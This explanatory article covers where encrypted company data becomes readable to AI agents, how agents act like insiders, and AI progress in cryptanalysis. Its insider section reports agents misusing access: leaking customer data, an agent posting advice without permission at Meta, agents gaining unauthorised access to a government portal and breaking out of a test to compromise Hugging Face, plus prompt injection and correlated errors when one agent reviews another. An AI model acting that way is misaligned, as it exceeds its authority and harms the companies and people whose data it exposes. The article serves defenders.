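# How AI systems can gain access to encrypted company data and communications, and how organisations limit it

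## Where encrypted company data becomes readable

Encryption transforms readable data into a form that cannot be understood without a secret value called the key. Companies encrypt their document archives, databases, mail and messages to keep them unreadable to network eavesdroppers and to anyone who obtains a lost or stolen disk, and to satisfy regulators. Many of these companies now also run AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as file access, mail or a command line. An agent takes several steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

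An agent can read encrypted data without breaking the encryption. Programs decrypt the files a company uses so that people can work on them, and an agent that receives a file after this step gets the readable version. In other cases, the agent holds a credential (a password, token, certificate or key that proves its holder is allowed to act), and the system decrypts the data at the agent's request. The data an agent can read therefore depends on where decryption happens and who can use the key there.

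### Plaintext, ciphertext and keys

Cryptographers call readable data plaintext and encrypted data ciphertext. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes the federal government's cryptographic standards, defines plaintext as data that has meaning without decryption and ciphertext as data in its encrypted form. Neither has to be text. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) point out in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that a plaintext can also be an audio file, an image or a spreadsheet.

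A key is a value that determines how an encryption algorithm operates. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the agency's guidelines, specifies in its definition that only someone who knows the key can reproduce or reverse the operation. The draft compares a key to the combination of a safe, since a thick door does not stop a thief who has the combination.

The two main kinds of encryption are symmetric and asymmetric. A symmetric algorithm, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. An asymmetric algorithm uses a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a private key, which only its holder can use to decrypt it.

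A NIST draft lists individuals, organisations, devices and processes (running programs) among the entities that can own and use a key. The draft requires a human sponsor to manage a program's key, for instance by replacing it when necessary, but the program itself uses the key. Encryption works the same way whether a person or a program holds the key. Its aim is confidentiality, which NIST defines as keeping information from *unauthorised* parties, and somebody has to decide separately who is authorised.

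### Four arrangements

Companies use encryption in four usual arrangements, often several at once on the same data.

| Arrangement | Who holds the key | Whom it keeps out | Who still gets plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | The two ends of one connection | Anyone listening on the network between them | The server at the receiving end |
| At rest | Usually the storage provider, or a key management service | Anyone who obtains the disks or the stored data without the key | Any account with permission to read |
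| Client-side | The customer | The storage provider | Any program on the customer's side that can use the key |
| End-to-end | The devices of the people communicating | The company that carries the messages, and anyone who breaks into it | Sender and recipients, on their devices |

Encryption in transit protects data moving between a company's site and a cloud provider, or between two services. According to Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*, this involves encrypting the data before transmission, authenticating the endpoints, and, on arrival, decrypting the data and verifying that nobody has modified it. The usual protocol is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which web browsers also use.

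TLS protects data from eavesdroppers only until it reaches the receiving server, which decrypts it. That server may not be the final destination. Google Cloud, for example, runs a worldwide layer of front-end servers that decrypt incoming TLS traffic and then route it to the service the customer requested. Each further connection along the way needs its own encryption.

Encryption at rest covers stored data. S3, a storage service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has automatically encrypted every newly uploaded file, or "object", since 5 January 2023. It encrypts each object as it writes it to disk and decrypts it when the customer requests it. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* says that for a reader with valid credentials and access permission, there is "no difference" between reading an encrypted object and reading an unencrypted one. A presigned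 URL, a web link that carries its own permission to fetch a file, also works the same way for both. AWS's *Default encryption FAQ* confirms that customers did not have to change how they accessed their objects when AWS introduced the default.

Encryption at rest is designed to protect data that falls into an attacker's hands, typically through a stolen disk. Google Cloud says it helps ensure that the attacker cannot read the data "without also having access to the encryption keys". It does not protect against a request made through the normal login with a valid password.

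By default, the storage provider manages the keys. Amazon S3 encrypts each object with a unique key and encrypts that key with a root key, which it changes regularly. Customers who want more control can keep their keys in a key management service. They can also supply a key with each request, though since April 2026 AWS has disabled this option by default for new buckets. S3 performs the encryption and decryption even when the customer supplies the key, so the plaintext still appears inside the storage service.

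With client-side encryption, the customer's own software encrypts each file before sending it to S3, which doesn't detect the encryption and stores the file like any other object. AWS's *Client-side and server-side encryption* states that the data is never exposed to any third party, "including AWS". This stops the storage provider's staff, and anyone who breaks into the provider's storage, from reading the files, but it doesn't stop software on the customer's side. An archive application that encrypts a contract has to decrypt it later, and any program that can call that application or use the same key can get the contract too.

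In end-to-end encryption, only the communicating parties' devices hold the keys, so the service carrying the messages cannot read them. Knodel and colleagues describe a chat message as travelling from the sender to the platform and then to the recipient. Without end-to-end encryption, the platform can read every message it carries. With it, the sender's device encrypts the message, the platform forwards the ciphertext, and the recipient's device decrypts it with a secret key that was created on that device and that the platform never had. An insider at the platform, a hacker who breaks into its servers or an authority that demands its records therefore gets only ciphertext.

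Formally, end-to-end encryption guarantees that an outsider who knows a message's length and has any realistic amount of computing power cannot guess *any* function of its content appreciably better than by chance. Such a function might be the message's first letter, or whether it contains a given word. Summaries and search indexes are also functions of the content, which is why AI processing of end-to-end encrypted messages raises questions of its own. The guarantee covers everything between the devices, but the message is plaintext on the devices because people have to read it.

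### Envelope encryption and key management services

Most of a company's archive is likely to be encrypted at rest. Encrypting a file leaves the company with a key to protect, and if every file has its own key, there are as many keys to protect as files. Large storage systems manage these keys with a method called envelope encryption.

The solution is to encrypt the keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. (AWS calls the master key a KMS key, and Google calls it a key encryption key.) Write *M* for the file, *d* for the data key and *k* for the master key. The system computes two things:

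- *C* = Encrypt(*d*, *M*), the encrypted file
- *W* = Encrypt(*k*, *d*), the encrypted or "wrapped" data key

It stores *W* and *C* together and discards the readable copy of *d*. To read the file, a program first recovers *d* = Decrypt(*k*, *W*) and then *M* = Decrypt(*d*, *C*). The wrapped key *W* is safe to store next to the file because it is useless without *k*.

One master key can encrypt a very large number of data keys, so the company has few keys to guard closely. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends generating a new data key every time a program writes data and never using the same one for two users' data. Changing the master key also takes less work, because the company can re-encrypt just the data keys, which are tiny, and leave the files as they are.

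Keys can be encrypted in more layers, as in a NIST example with three. An organisation has several applications, each with its own wrapping key, and application B has many data keys. One data key encrypts a file, application B's wrapping key encrypts that data key, and the organisation's public key encrypts the wrapping key. To read the file, someone must use the organisation's private key to decrypt the wrapping key, then use the wrapping key to decrypt the data key, and the data key to decrypt the file. As AWS puts it, eventually "one key must remain in plaintext", or nobody could decrypt anything. In NIST's example, the private key should be kept offline, perhaps in a safe that two people must open together, unless the storage system itself protects it.

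When people consult an encrypted archive all day, its master key is kept in a key management service rather than a safe. The service holds encryption keys and decrypts on request for accounts that its policy allows. AWS keeps its customers' master keys in hardware security modules, which are dedicated cryptographic machines, and provides no way to export the keys in readable form. Customers attach a policy to each key specifying who may manage it and who may use it. A key management service normally handles the data keys that encrypt files, not the files themselves. Google Cloud designed its service for keys and limits the input to each encryption or decryption to 64 KiB, which is enough for a data key but too little for most documents.

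AWS sets out the exchange between S3 and the key management service step by step. When somebody uploads a file:

1. S3 asks the key management service for a data key under a particular master key.
2. The key management service generates a data key, encrypts a copy of it under the master key, and sends S3 both the readable and the encrypted copy.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the readable data key and removes that key from memory as soon as possible.
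4. S3 stores the encrypted data key with the encrypted file.

When somebody asks for the file back:

1. S3 sends the encrypted data key to the key management service.
2. The key management service decrypts it with the same master key and returns the readable data key.
3. S3 decrypts the file and again removes the data key from memory as soon as possible.

S3 then sends the plaintext over a TLS connection. The person or program that requested the file never handles a key, and the exchange looks like an ordinary download.

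Companies can also run envelope encryption inside their own applications. In Google Cloud's version, the application generates the data key, encrypts the file locally, and calls the key management service only to wrap the data key and, later, to unwrap it. The application then holds both the readable data key and the plaintext. In both designs, the master key never leaves the key management service unencrypted. This protects the master key, but the system still releases the file in readable form whenever an authorised account requests it.

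### Two permissions

An account can read a file stored this way if it has permission to fetch the file and to decrypt the file's data key. In AWS, the first permission is s3:GetObject, which applies to the stored object, and the second is kms:Decrypt, which applies to the master key. The two are separate entries in separate policies.

A payroll archive stored in AWS might be encrypted under its own master key, so that reading it requires permission both to fetch the files and to use the key. An analyst in the personnel department who has both permissions opens the files without noticing that they are encrypted. A storage administrator who can fetch anything in the company's buckets but isn't included in the key's policy can't download them. According to AWS's documentation, the error message states that the key does not exist or that the requester is "not allowed to access" it. An application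 that can use the key but can't fetch the files has nothing to decrypt.

A separate decrypt permission can limit who reads a file, if the key's policy grants it narrowly. Under Amazon S3's default encryption, accounts don't need that permission, because Amazon manages the keys and decrypts the file for every account that has access to it. A company that truthfully reports that all its stored files are encrypted may be referring to this default, so its statement doesn't show how many accounts can read them.

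In AWS, S3 also ties each wrapped data key to an "encryption context", by default the identifier of the object or its bucket, and decryption fails if a later request carries a different context. This doesn't stop an authorised account, because S3 supplies the context itself. Some encrypted documents add a different kind of check through usage rights, which are permissions that determine what a reader may do with the document, such as view or copy it.

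Both permissions belong to accounts. AWS authenticates and authorises requests to its key management service with the same credentials and policies that it uses for all its other services. If an analyst, a nightly backup job and an AI agent present the same valid credential in the same way, they get the same response. Encryption at rest is not designed to stop an authorised program. A company may have used a simple script to read its payroll archive in 2020 and may use an AI agent built on a language model in 2026, but the same permissions apply to both unless the company gives the agent a different account.

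### The parts of an AI agent, and where plaintext passes through them

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The systems it covers take in instructions, gather further information from other resources based on those instructions, process the results, possibly take some action, and return a response.

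The *model* turns input text into output text and cannot open a file or send a message by itself. An ordinary controlling program passes text to the model, reads its output and carries out the requests it contains. The *tools* are the functions that this program can run for the model, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or starting a command. Booth and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets models and agents discover and use outside tools and data sources.

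The *context window* is the text that the model can take in at one time. It contains the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. The model does not itself retain any of this after a session ends, so many agents have a *memory*. The controlling program saves notes, summaries or old conversations in a file or database and later copies the relevant ones back into the context window. The agent's tools act under *accounts*, which may belong to an employee or be created by the company for the agent. The storage service releases data based on which account the agent is using.

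Suppose an employee asks an agent to check a supplier's invoices against a contract in the encrypted archive. Plaintext then appears at these points:

1. **In the storage service.** The model's output contains a request for the contract, and the controlling program calls the storage service under the agent's account. The account has both permissions, so the service obtains the data key and decrypts the file.
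2. **In the controlling program.** The contract travels over TLS, and the machine that runs the agent decrypts it on arrival. Encryption at rest has by now finished its work, and this copy is an ordinary readable document in a program's memory.
3. **At the model.** The controlling program puts the contract's text into the context window. If the company rents its model from an outside provider, this means sending the text to that provider's servers. TLS again keeps out eavesdroppers on the way, and again the protection ends at the far end of the connection, where in the ordinary arrangement the model works on readable text. The contract has now left the company, although nobody has defeated any encryption.
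4. **In the output.** The answer may quote the contract. The agent may also pass parts of it to another tool, for example into a draft mail to the supplier.
5. **In memory and logs.** The controlling program may save a summary for next time, and a log may keep the whole exchange.

The third point recurs within a single task. Booth and colleagues note that the agent may fetch tools and resources several times, updating the model with new data each time. If the first invoice refers to an amendment, the agent fetches the amendment too and adds its text to the contract's in the context window. In a common design, the controlling program resends all the accumulated text to the model at every step. A company that runs the model on its own machines avoids sending the text to an outside provider, but the data still becomes readable at the other points.

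The summaries and logs at the fifth point are derived data, as are search indexes, agent memory and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text for search). Derived data can reveal much of the original, but it does not inherit the original's encryption. The agent's summary of the contract is stored with the rest of its memory, under the key and permissions that apply there. AWS allows a customer to disable a master key, after which S3 can no longer obtain the data keys that open the files under it. If the company disabled the master key for its contract archive, the archived contract would become unreadable, but the agent's summary would remain readable.

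## How an AI agent can act like an insider

A storage service gives an analyst and an AI agent the same access if both present the same valid credential. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the danger from people who already have access. They developed the idea for employees and contractors, but much of it also applies to a program with an account.

### What counts as an insider

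*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It defines an insider threat as the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation, "wittingly or unwittingly".

Insider threats are often divided into malicious, negligent and compromised forms. A malicious insider causes harm on purpose, for example by taking a customer list to a new employer. A negligent one causes it through carelessness. CISA separates people who know the rules and ignore them from people who make a mistake, such as mistyping an address and emailing a sensitive document to a competitor. A compromised insider is someone who has been tricked into helping an outsider, or whose account an outsider has taken over. CISA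 doesn't list this form separately, but Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust does in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

Companies lose more money to careless insiders than to malicious ones. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 354 organisations for DTEX, which sells software for monitoring insiders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, negligence and mistakes accounted for 53% of the money these organisations lost to insider incidents, malicious acts for 27%, and outsiders tricking employees for the remaining 20%.

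CISA's definition of an insider applies to people. The agency revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020, but SecureWorld points out that the new material on AI covers people who use AI to deceive employees, not AI systems that have their own access. In the same article, Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity software company SailPoint, argues that insiders now include "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise".

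One objection to calling an AI agent an insider is that the word suggests intent, which software may lack. DTEX partly accepts this. Its analysts describe human insiders with "personas", profiles that include a person's motives. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* applies a persona only where a human contributes intent or control, not to an agent on its own.

The usual reply is that "insider" describes access. CISA's definition already covers people who meant no harm, such as the sender of a mistyped email. The training company QA makes the same argument in a sponsored post published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals. QA says AI systems "do not need motive" to do great damage if they have excessive permissions and poor oversight.

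A service that stores encrypted data checks permissions, not motives, but much of a company's work against insider threats concerns motives. Managers watch for grievances, for instance, and the personnel department warns the security team about a bitter dismissal. These measures don't help with a program. *Insider-like access* is therefore a safer term than "insider" for describing AI agents. It means access that a program has because the organisation gave it an account, a credential or a place on its network, as it would an employee. The term leaves open whether the program can intend anything.

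### What a threat model states

Before choosing defences, security teams write a threat model, which is a description of what could go wrong in a system and who or what could cause it. It normally covers five things:

- **Assets:** what the company wants to protect.
- **Actors:** the people or programs that could cause harm.
- **Abilities:** what each actor can do at the start, such as log in, send mail to staff or steal a disk.
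- **Entry points:** the places where an actor can get at the system.
- **Assumptions:** what the team takes for granted and doesn't defend against.

A company might keep its supplier contracts in an encrypted archive. In a simple threat model, the contracts are the asset and the actor is a thief who can steal a disk from the data centre. The company's security team assumes that nobody outside the company can use the decryption key. Encryption at rest protects well against this threat.

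If the company then gives an agent access to the archive, the assets also include the agent's summaries and logs. Every email or document the agent reads becomes a possible entry point, because its text can affect what the agent does next. Most companies also assume that a request from an employee's account reflects what the employee meant to do, which may be false once an agent uses the account.

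### Four ways an agent can expose data

**The agent makes a mistake while doing what it was asked.** Nobody is trying to steal the data. The agent uses permissions that the company gave it, so every access check succeeds and human review is the remaining safeguard. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports an example that Rob Juncker of the email security company Mimecast gave at a 2026 conference. A company that wanted to automate its marketing gave agents all its customer data, sales records and internal communications, with no human oversight. The agents emailed customer data to the wrong clients and copied competitors in on messages. The story is hard to check because TechTarget doesn't name the company, and Juncker's firm sells protection against such leaks.

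A better-documented error, at Meta in March 2026, resulted from an AI agent's advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* relays an account first published by the news site The Information. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent responded without permission. An employee followed its advice, which exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. ITPro reports that the data included sensitive user data. Meta confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled", which could be true even if the data was exposed.

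By this account, the Meta agent did not need access to the exposed data, because an employee made the change that exposed it. Stricter limits on which files the agent could read would therefore not have prevented the exposure. Requiring someone to approve the agent's posts might have, if that person had spotted the error. Companies often rely on a person to decide whether to act on an agent's output, but the Meta employee trusted the output and acted on it.

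**An employee uses the agent to take data.** The employee already has permission to read the data. DTEX tested this with Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic that can operate programs on a user's computer. In one simulation, which took 24 minutes, the agent summarised sales records and put the summary in a draft email, which did not need to be sent. In the other, which took 10 minutes, it packed selected files into an archive and transferred them out through its own application. According to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*, the researchers used simple prompts and exploited no software flaw. The agent worked through the employee's existing logins.

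The simulations show that an agent can do the work, but not that it does it faster than an employee would. DTEX reports no times for a person doing the same tasks by hand, and many people could paste a summary into an email in less than 24 minutes. The simulations do support DTEX's other concern, that agents make it harder to tell who did what. An agent usually runs under the user's account, so its actions look much like the user's own. In both simulations the instructions came from a phone, where DTEX's monitoring software could not read them.

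CyberScoop adds that a company that doesn't record prompts may never find out whether an employee ordered a leak or the agent caused it by mistake, so a dishonest employee could blame the agent. Alex Desmond of DTEX also worries about hiring fraud. Western technology companies have received many applications from people who secretly work for the North Korean government, and a company that hires one may also give that person an agent with access to its files.

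**An outsider misdirects the agent.** An outsider without an account may be able to put text in front of the agent, for instance in an email. The model may treat that text as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The agent then uses its own permissions, or its user's, on the outsider's behalf, much like an employee who falls for a fraudulent email. Passwords and login checks offer much less protection here, because they keep the outsider out of the archive but the agent is already logged in.

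**The model exceeds its authority unprompted.** An agent may collect data that nobody asked for as a step towards its task, using the permissions it was given and any other credentials it comes across. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* mentions two incidents from mid-2026. In one, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal. In the other, agents broke out of a controlled test and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Instructions fail as a safeguard when an agent acts this way. A company may expect an agent to stay out of an unlocked folder when told to, as an employee usually would.

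| Case | Who wants the data | Whose permissions open it | Safeguard that loses force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error while doing as asked | Nobody | The agent's, or those of an employee who follows its advice | Human review, if nobody checks the output or people trust it too readily |
| Misuse by an employee | The employee | The employee's | Attribution, because the agent's actions look like the employee's |
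| Misdirection by an outsider | The outsider | The agent's or its user's | The login, because the agent has already passed it |
| Unprompted overreach | No person | The agent's, plus any credentials it can find | Instructions about what to leave alone |

A real incident can fit more than one row. The Meta agent made an error by giving bad advice, and it also overreached slightly by responding without permission.

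An agent that exceeds its authority can also combine features of an insider and an outsider. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. The ten most cost-effective items included threat modelling for AI "self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. Such a system starts with an account and a place on the network, as an insider does, but has to find and use weaknesses to get further, as an outside hacker would. The agents that compromised Hugging Face began inside somebody else's test environment and were complete outsiders to Hugging Face.

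An AI agent that has a hacker's skills and starts inside the network poses a problem for companies that defend against hackers and insiders separately. These companies use strong barriers at the edge of the network to stop hackers, and supervision and rules to manage staff. The agent is already past the barriers, and the supervision was designed for people.

### How agents differ from employees

An agent can work through files around the clock and faster than anyone can follow. Gekker and colleagues expect that as agents grow more numerous and capable, people will be able to observe only a small part of what they do. Requiring approval for each sensitive action doesn't fully solve this, because reviewers who face a long queue of requests they didn't start get tired and begin to approve them without reading. Some of these authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or tools for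 monitoring agents, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge those markets. Reviewer fatigue is still plausible, since it follows from the number of requests.

A company can also run many copies of one model, which weakens an old protection against insiders. Many organisations require two people to approve sensitive actions, such as releasing a payroll file, because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time. If each reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in ten and their errors are independent, both will approve the same bad request one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the reviewers are two copies of a model that make exactly the same errors, the second approves every bad request the first approves, and the rate stays at one in ten.

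Real models would usually fall between these figures. Gekker and colleagues say that agents trained on similar data are likely to share weaknesses, and that the same misleading input may fool them all. They advise against relying on one agent to review another as the main safeguard.

Agents also differ from employees in the breadth of their access. Companies built their access systems for people with stable roles, so a payroll clerk gets the payroll files and a salesperson gets the customer records. An agent may need some access to every system for a single task and none an hour later. The easy solution is to let it use all of an employee's permissions. In DTEX's tests, the agent could reach the company's shared documents, the user's email, the sales system and any file the user could open on the computer. An employee with the same permissions may never look at most of those files.

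An agent can also keep its access after the employee who granted it leaves. TechTarget reports another of Juncker's anecdotes, in which an employee gave a research agent their own login. The agent copied all the organisation's cloud files to another storage account. The employee later left, but the security team had not disabled the login, and the agent kept running. The team noticed only when its tools detected more automated requests than a person would make. Closing accounts when people leave is a basic precaution, and it matters more when a program can keep using the account every day.

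AI agents also learn company rules differently from employees. Employees take courses, sign policies and learn from colleagues which clients or files need special care. Even so, they may not know the rules. TechTarget cites a survey by the security training company KnowBe4 in which only 18.5% of employees were aware of their employer's AI policy. An agent has the general behaviour its developer trained into the model, plus the rules the company puts in its instructions. It won't pick up unwritten rules from colleagues. A company can give a new written rule to every copy of an agent at once, which it can't do with staff, but the copies may not all follow it.

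Sanctions deter employees because someone who copies the customer database risks dismissal, a lawsuit or prison. An agent has no salary or reputation, so warning it in its instructions that violations lead to dismissal is an empty threat. It also lacks some of the usual motives for stealing. CISA attributes deliberate insider harm to personal gain or grievance, such as resentment over a missed promotion.

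A company can still discipline the employee who misused an agent or the team that deployed it carelessly. But it first has to establish who was responsible, which is harder when the agent works with borrowed credentials.

### How often companies report such incidents

The largest figures on agents as insiders come from Trellix, which sells security products. It surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security, 95% of the companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous 12 months. At the 587 companies that had an insider incident, AI or autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of incidents. Careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users accounted for 43%, and deliberate abuse by such users accounted for 29%.

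The 95% figure doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious, as Help Net Security points out. One incident of any size is enough for a company to count, and "linked" could cover both an agent that published a customer database and an agent that an employee happened to be using when something else went wrong. Almost all of the companies reported some kind of insider incident, which suggests that the survey defined the term broadly.

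The 28% figure is more useful because it compares agents with people, but it depends on how security chiefs classify incidents. The Meta exposure could count as an AI incident, because an agent gave the advice, or as employee carelessness, because a person followed it. Theft of files by an employee using an agent could count as deliberate abuse or as an AI incident. In the same survey, 63% of respondents said they did not have enough visibility into how employees use AI tools, so many of them were classifying incidents they could only partly see.

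Companies don't agree on whether AI agents are insiders. In Trellix's survey, 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. In the Ponemon Institute's survey for DTEX, only 19% classified agents as equivalent to human insiders, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The two questions are different, and a security chief could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second, because an agent can pose a risk of leaking company data without being much like a human employee.

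## Can an AI system break the encryption itself?

An AI agent with the right account gets decrypted files by requesting them. Without one, it would have to get past the encryption. People use "breaking encryption" to mean four ways of doing that. An attacker can defeat the cipher, the mathematical method that scrambles the data. They can exploit a programming error in the software that runs the cipher, or guess a weak password that unlocks the key. They can also infer what a message is about from the size and timing of the encrypted traffic, leaving the encryption intact.

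AI systems made progress on several of these in 2025 and 2026, but none of the published results lets anyone read data protected by full-strength AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

### Guessing keys and passwords

A 128-bit key is a random string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Someone who tries them one after another will, on average, find the right one halfway through. For a secret with *n* bits of uncertainty and *r* guesses a second, the average time is

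*T* = 2^(*n* − 1) / *r*

| Secret | Guesses per second | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit key | 10^12 | About 5 × 10^18 years |
| Password with 40 bits of uncertainty | 10^12 | About half a second |
| The same password behind a slow key-derivation function | 10^4 | About 1.7 years |

The first figure, about 5 × 10^18 years, is roughly 400 million times the age of the universe. A more intelligent system would not guess any better, because a properly generated key is random. No key is a better first guess than any other, and a wrong guess rules out only itself. A very capable model might obtain more computers, but a million times as many would still need 5 trillion years. To finish in one year on the original hardware, it would need a mathematical shortcut that cut the work by a factor of 5 × 10^18.

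Passwords are much weaker. A password of eight random lowercase letters and digits has just over 40 bits of uncertainty, and 40 bits means about a trillion equally likely possibilities. Software that turns a password into a key can compensate with a slow key-derivation function, which deliberately takes a lot of computing work. The password's owner does the calculation once and barely notices the delay, but an attacker has to repeat it for every guess.

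A slow function helps less against a rich attacker, because a thousand times the hardware cuts 1.7 years to about 15 hours. Ten more bits of uncertainty would instead raise the 1.7 years to nearly 1,800. Six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 have about 78 bits and would take some 3,500 years on average to guess, even at 10^12 guesses a second.

The words have to be random because a skilled model can guess passwords that people invent in fewer tries. With information about an employee's interests and the company's habits, it can try the likely ones first. These guessing rates also assume that the attacker has a copy of the encrypted file and can test guesses privately, whereas a login page can lock the attacker out after a few attempts. An agent already inside a company can usually find a stored credential more easily than it can guess one.

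### Looking for a weakness in the cipher

Cryptanalysis is the search for mathematical shortcuts, and a model skilled at it could reduce the work needed to break encryption. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, distinguishes two ways of using AI for it. The older approach trains a neural network on samples of plaintext and ciphertext in the hope that it finds a pattern. In the newer approach, a language model analyses the algorithm's design, as a human cryptographer would.

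At the start of 2026, neither neural networks nor language models looked like a threat to encryption. The March survey *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reported that neural networks had succeeded only against weakened ciphers. Most language models scored under 2% on the Vigenère cipher, which people learned to break in the 19th century.

The survey's conclusion about language models was out of date by July. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 tasks, each on a different cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes were unsuccessful candidates from NIST competitions. A program ran each attack against a fresh secret, so a model could pass only if its attack worked. The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes for which people already knew practical attacks. They broke between 6 and 12 of the other 142 at full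 strength. Two models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, one of the unsuccessful candidates, through a flaw that the researchers believe nobody had reported.

Some of these researchers work at Anthropic, which published two further results the same month. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, then a candidate for a NIST standard for digital signatures. A signature proves who wrote a message, so breaking HAWK would let an attacker forge signatures but not read encrypted data. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. According to The Hacker News (2026), recovering a key this way takes under four hours on a large server, but HAWK-256 exists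 only as a practice target. The attack remains impractical against the versions meant for use.

HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved in *HAWK* that knowing a certain kind of symmetry in the scheme's mathematics would at least halve its bits of security, and the model built on their proof by finding one that worked. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports van Gent's view that only a modest step had been missing, and adds that a person reached similar results later that week.

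In the other result, Mythos Preview made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the ten used by full 128-bit AES. The attacker would still need the encrypted forms of about 2^105 (4 × 10^31) texts of their own choosing, all under the same key, which is far more than any company will ever encrypt.

The AES result is also harder to check than the one on HAWK, because nobody can run the whole attack. The evidence is a mathematical argument and tests of the attack's parts. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking the result, and the company acknowledges that they aren't experts in cryptography. Anthropic says it consulted academics, but outsiders have less evidence to judge by than they do for HAWK, whose designers accepted the attack as valid.

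In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI system had broken RSA, a public-key method used across the internet. Martin (2026) describes these claims as false in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Anthropic had instead found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM matters for confidentiality because computers use it to agree on a secret key before they exchange data. Three independent researchers who reviewed the work told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). It would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, its basic units, and the observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms to build one.

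The finding still lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in "structured lattices", the type of mathematics that both standards use, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). A group of outside cryptographers expects somebody to improve the attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Nobody yet knows whether such improvements could ever threaten the real standards.

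*OpenAI, Anthropic and six other firms back faster encryption upgrades* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, relays an unconfirmed Financial Times story that traces recent warnings about encryption to private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. One detail concerns RSA-2048, a common version of the RSA encryption method. Outsiders can't check unpublished findings, so the story isn't good evidence that anyone has broken RSA.

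Companies still have reason to prepare, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later if the method fails. This matters for contracts or medical records that must stay secret for a decade. The outside cryptographers recommend continuing the move to quantum-resistant methods and using hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. They also want systems designed so that a company can replace one scheme quickly. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight large technology companies backed a US government call to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible.

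### Errors in cryptographic software

A sound cipher can fail if the program that runs it contains a mistake. OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that much of the internet relies on. In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) disclosed a high-severity flaw in the code that checks signed messages, including signed email. A specially made message could crash the program or possibly let the sender run code on the machine. The flaw was in how the program managed its memory, not in the mathematics of encryption. Such flaws can still expose encrypted data because someone who can run code inside a program may be able to read the keys and plaintext it is using.

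AI systems have become good at finding such errors. The security company AISLE used one to find all twelve flaws that OpenSSL fixed in its January 2026 release, and AISLE quotes the library's maintainers confirming that the company reported all of them. HackingPassion, a security blog, lists one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. In a later company post, *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort counts 20 flaws across three releases and says that OpenSSL accepted AISLE's fixes for half of them.

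The January findings are better confirmed than most claims about AI and encryption, since the people who maintain the code examined the reports and issued fixes. Anthropic's claims are broader and harder to check. The company says that Mythos Preview found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, but when it introduced the model, it withheld details of over 99% of the flaws found across all kinds of software because they had not yet been fixed. The makers of the wolfSSL library have backed up part of the claim with a published account of how the model helped to harden their code.

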